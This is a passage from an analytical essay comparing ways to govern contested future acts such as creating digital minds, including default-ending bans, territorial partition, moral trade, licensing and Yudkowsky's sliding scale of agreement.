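In the first column, the best of the four policies is a temporary ban that continues by default, and one that ends by default is worse than a permanent ban. In the second, the ban that ends by default is best, and the one that continues is worse than immediate permission. Calling a ban temporary therefore doesn't settle the dispute between the two outlooks, because if talks fail, a ban that continues by default favors the restrictive side and one that ends favors the permissive side. A simple majority vote at each deadline would come closest to procedural neutrality, though each side would have to risk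 losing.

Metzinger's version in particular also faces a serious objection, that it might forbid the research needed to lift the ban. He acknowledges that studying artificial suffering could produce the first case of it. The word "knowingly" makes this worse, because a laboratory that never asks whether its systems are conscious might stay within the ban, while one that investigates would break it. Metzinger can reply that scientists could learn a lot from humans and animals, whose suffering already exists, before they build anything. That may be enough for a theory of suffering in brains, but it might leave them unsure whether the theory applies to computers.

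*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the case for a ban altogether, arguing that the proposal is unsound as formulated and rests on a category error. A designer who half believes this would still have a reason to prefer a temporary ban to a permanent one, because a mistaken ban would do less harm if it were temporary.

A different weakness of the long reflection is that people may reflect for centuries and still disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares today's moral agreement to two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten meters. They are still close together, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about happiness and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest, or what kind of computer produces them most efficiently. Supporters of delay can answer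 that reflection would at least correct factual mistakes, but if the moral dispute remains, the default will eventually decide the outcome.

### Separate territories

People who will never agree could live apart. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that no single society would be best for everyone. His "framework for utopia" lets people form communities with rules as strict as they like, as long as nobody forces anyone to join or stay. Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, imagined a similar world as a chain of islands. He noted that he had reached the idea from liberal principles, Nozick from libertarian ones, and the blogger Mencius Moldbug from conservative ones. Because people can defend the design from such different starting points, it does fairly well on neutrality of justification.

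In a global version, the enforcer would assign territory, whether countries or galaxies. Each community would then make its own rules, which could include bans on digital minds or enhancement. The enforcer would stop invasions and anything dangerous that crosses a border, and would protect each person's right to leave.

Much of this is already true under a short list, because a minimal enforcer lets countries ban whatever they want at home. Partition adds a guaranteed share of territory and a right of exit, which matter both to traditional communities that fear their neighbors will crowd them out and to dissenters within them. But if talks about an act fail, each territory sets its own rule and the act continues wherever people want it. If talks about borders fail, whoever already holds the land or reaches the galaxy first will probably keep it.

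Partition suits people who only want to live away from an act, but not people who think the act wrongs someone wherever it happens. Douglas's plan for the western territories, for example, did nothing for the people enslaved there. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, Yudkowsky (2004) worried about a rule that would let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, even to create innocent beings and torture them. He observed that selfish voters might well approve such a rule because it would not harm any of them.

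Defenders of partition can reply that digital minds should also have the right to leave. But a mind that runs on a company's server can't leave on its own. The enforcer would have to inspect the computer, ask the mind whether it wanted to go, and find somewhere else to run it. Even that might not help because, as Forethought points out, developers could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Protecting these minds would take a global rule about how people may build them, which many permissive communities would contest. The reply works much better for enhancement, where an adult who dislikes the local rules can move.

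Partition may also be hard to undo. Yudkowsky considered an AI that would carry out each individual's wishes separately, but rejected it as a starting point because somebody would first have to decide who counts as an individual. He also argued that people who begin with a collective decision can later choose to separate, but once they have separated, they have no process for deciding together again. If the founders of a partitioned world wrongly excluded digital minds, there might be nobody with the authority to correct the mistake.

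### Buying limits

Opponents of an act can sometimes restrict it through trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. Victoria agrees to donate 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it, although they still disagree about animals.

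Forethought thinks such deals could bring enormous gains in space. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar society and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, provided good treatment was cheap.

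Suppose a permissive group and a restrictive group each hold 50 distant galaxies. The permissive group plans to fill its galaxies with digital minds, doesn't care whether they suffer, and values each galaxy at 1. A welfare standard that prevented the suffering would lower that value to 0.9. The restrictive group values each of its own galaxies at 0.1 but counts every galaxy where minds suffer as a loss of 1.

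The restrictive group offers to hand over some galaxies if the other side adopts the standard everywhere. How many it has to offer depends on what happens if the talks fail.

| If talks fail | Value to the permissive group | Value to the restrictive group | Fewest galaxies that buy the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering stays legal | 50 | −45 | 6 |
| A coin toss decides | 47.5 | −20 | 3 |
| The standard binds everyone | 45 | 5 | 0 |

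When suffering is legal by default, the permissive group accepts six galaxies because 56 galaxies at 0.9 are worth 50.4 to it, slightly more than it had. The restrictive group keeps 44 galaxies, worth 4.4 to it, which is far better than −45. It would be better off even if it gave up all 50, so a tough negotiator could demand many more than six.

When the standard is the default, the two sides don't trade, because the permissive group would give up at most five galaxies to escape the standard and the restrictive group would want at least 46 to allow the suffering. So the minds are protected under all three defaults, as long as the two sides reach a deal, but the default determines which side, if either, gives up galaxies. Ord notes that, in general, a voluntary trade has to leave both sides better off than the default, which limits the deals they can make.

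Trade could make the strong claim more likely to come true, at least for territory. The restrictive group gives up resources to get the rule it wants, so the permissive group ends up with 56 galaxies or more. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might not mind, but a group that also hopes its own way of life will spread would object.

In some disputes, the two sides have nothing to trade. Forethought warns that they may gain little from a bargain if each side values every additional galaxy as much as the last and they want to use the galaxies in incompatible ways. A welfare standard also offers nothing to a person who thinks only God may create minds.

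Threats are a greater danger. Suppose the permissive group loses nothing by treating its minds well, and so would do it anyway. The restrictive group then starts at 5 and has no reason to give up any galaxies. But if the permissive group can credibly threaten to torment its minds, the restrictive group faces −45 without a deal and would hand over all its galaxies to prevent that. Ord described a milder version of the problem, in which someone starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. He expected people to stop making such offers if they did more harm than good.

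Forethought is more worried about threats, because some must be carried out to keep threats credible. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. People with scruples are also less likely to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to those who do.

The enforcer could ban such threats, and even a permissive group might accept that ban, since it could be the next target. But to enforce it, the enforcer would need to know whether a company that offers to stop mistreating its digital minds would have mistreated them anyway. Ord calls this a problem of *counterfactual trust*. AI might help to write contracts that nobody can break, but a contract can't show what someone would have done without it. A flat ban on torturing digital minds would remove the means of extortion,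 but under a unanimity rule the group that profits from the extortion could veto the ban.

### Permission with conditions

A license lets people perform an act if they meet certain standards. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively offer the fullest set of candidate standards for digital minds. They think developers should design a mind so that it is likely to approve of having been created, and should avoid creating one that is likely to be miserable even if it would approve. They also think that if a mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they don't consider consent enough, because a developer could engineer a mind to give it, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

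A global license could turn these ideas into a procedure. A developer would submit a design and evidence about how the mind would fare. If the licensing body approved, the developer could create a limited number of copies, and inspectors would check on them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind with open-source code and full access to the company's computers. It would report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else. If a mind was suffering, the developer would have to change its living conditions and stop making copies. The developer would also need to set money aside in advance for the existing minds, since they would still exist if the license were withdrawn.

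Other acts could require licenses too. A clinic might have to show that its patients understood an enhancement, and anyone launching a probe might have to put one of Forethought's nightwatchmen on board.

Which side a deadlock over standards favors depends on what people may do until they agree. If creating a digital mind requires a license and the licensing body can't settle on a test, the deadlock amounts to a ban, but if people may create such minds until standards exist, it has the same effect as having no rule. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* takes the first approach.

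The main difficulty is that no one knows how to tell whether a digital mind is doing well. Suppose developers submit 1,000 designs, 100 of which would produce miserable minds, and a test correctly classifies 80% of both the good and the bad designs. Then 20 bad designs and 720 good ones pass, so about 2.7% of the approved designs are bad, compared with 10% of submissions. If the test is no better than a coin toss, 50 bad designs and 450 good ones pass, and 10% of the approved designs are still bad. A license based on that second test would halve the number of digital minds without making them any better off on average.

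Supporters can answer that a cap limits the damage while inspectors learn. If developers made a million copies of each approved design, the 20 mistakes in the first case would produce 20 million miserable minds. Capping each design at 1,000 copies until a later review would reduce that to 20,000. This is a good reply if suffering becomes easier to detect once the minds exist. If it doesn't, the review will be as unreliable as the original test, and the choice is again between banning the minds and taking the risk.

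Conditions also can't satisfy someone who objects to creating any digital mind, however happy. For her, a license is worse than silence in one respect, because a global authority then approves an act she considers wrong.

### Yudkowsky's rule for saying no

All these designs leave open how much agreement a limit should need. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, but only where these idealized wishes agreed strongly enough. He wrote that it should be easier to block such agreement than to create it, and that the AI should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

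The "no" in that sentence mostly refers to things the AI would prevent, and a ban is a way of preventing something. The sentence therefore supports a short list less than it may seem to, even though it makes an enforcer easier to stop than to start. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI would need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. In his example, if our distant descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't encourage everyone to eat it, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

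By this standard, the more a ban rules out, the more agreement it needs. A ban on torturing digital minds rules out a fairly small part of what the future could hold, so it might pass with far less than unanimity. A permanent ban on creating any digital minds rules out much more. A permanent ban on leaving the solar system would practically steer humanity into one narrow future, so it should need the most agreement.

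Opponents of a ban would still have a strong defense. Yudkowsky wanted to count the strength of people's wishes as well as their number, so that a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused preference held by 60%. People can't exaggerate their idealized wishes, but nobody knows how to calculate them, so an assembly of real people could borrow only the sliding scale. It might require 55% of the vote for a narrow ban that expires in ten years and 90% for a broad, permanent one. Permission would remain the default, but a single objector could no longer block a ban.

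Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky added a passage worrying that the rule demanded so much agreement that it would be too hard to replace a bad system with a better one, and he demoted it to an optional feature. He also refused to build any list of inalienable rights into the AI at the start, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He admitted that this left open the possibility that a selfish majority would permit the torture of digital minds, and the main safeguard he offered was a person who could look at the predicted result and switch the AI off. Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that when people's idealized wishes lead in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. That advice fits a temporary ban on irreversible acts better than a permanent ban or silence.

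Designers could also combine these rules. They might ban the creation of digital minds until 2050, then license it under a cap, and forbid torture throughout so that nobody could use it as a threat. The table shows how each design, used alone, affects the two claims.

| Design | Whom it favors if talks fail | Weak claim: the ban's opponents get their rule | Strong claim: permissive values come to dominate |
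|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban that continues unless lifted | Restrictive side | Reversed | Blocked while the ban lasts |
| Temporary ban that ends unless renewed | Permissive side | True after the end date | Delayed |
| Separate territories | Permissive side, and whoever already holds the territory | True of what happens elsewhere | Less likely if shares are fixed |
| Trade, with permission as the default | Permissive side | True unless the other side pays | More likely in terms of territory |
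| License required before the act | Restrictive side | Reversed until people agree on a test | Less likely if caps hold |
| Sliding scale of agreement | Permissive side | Weaker for narrow bans, nearly unchanged for broad ones | Less likely only if the bans that pass slow growth |
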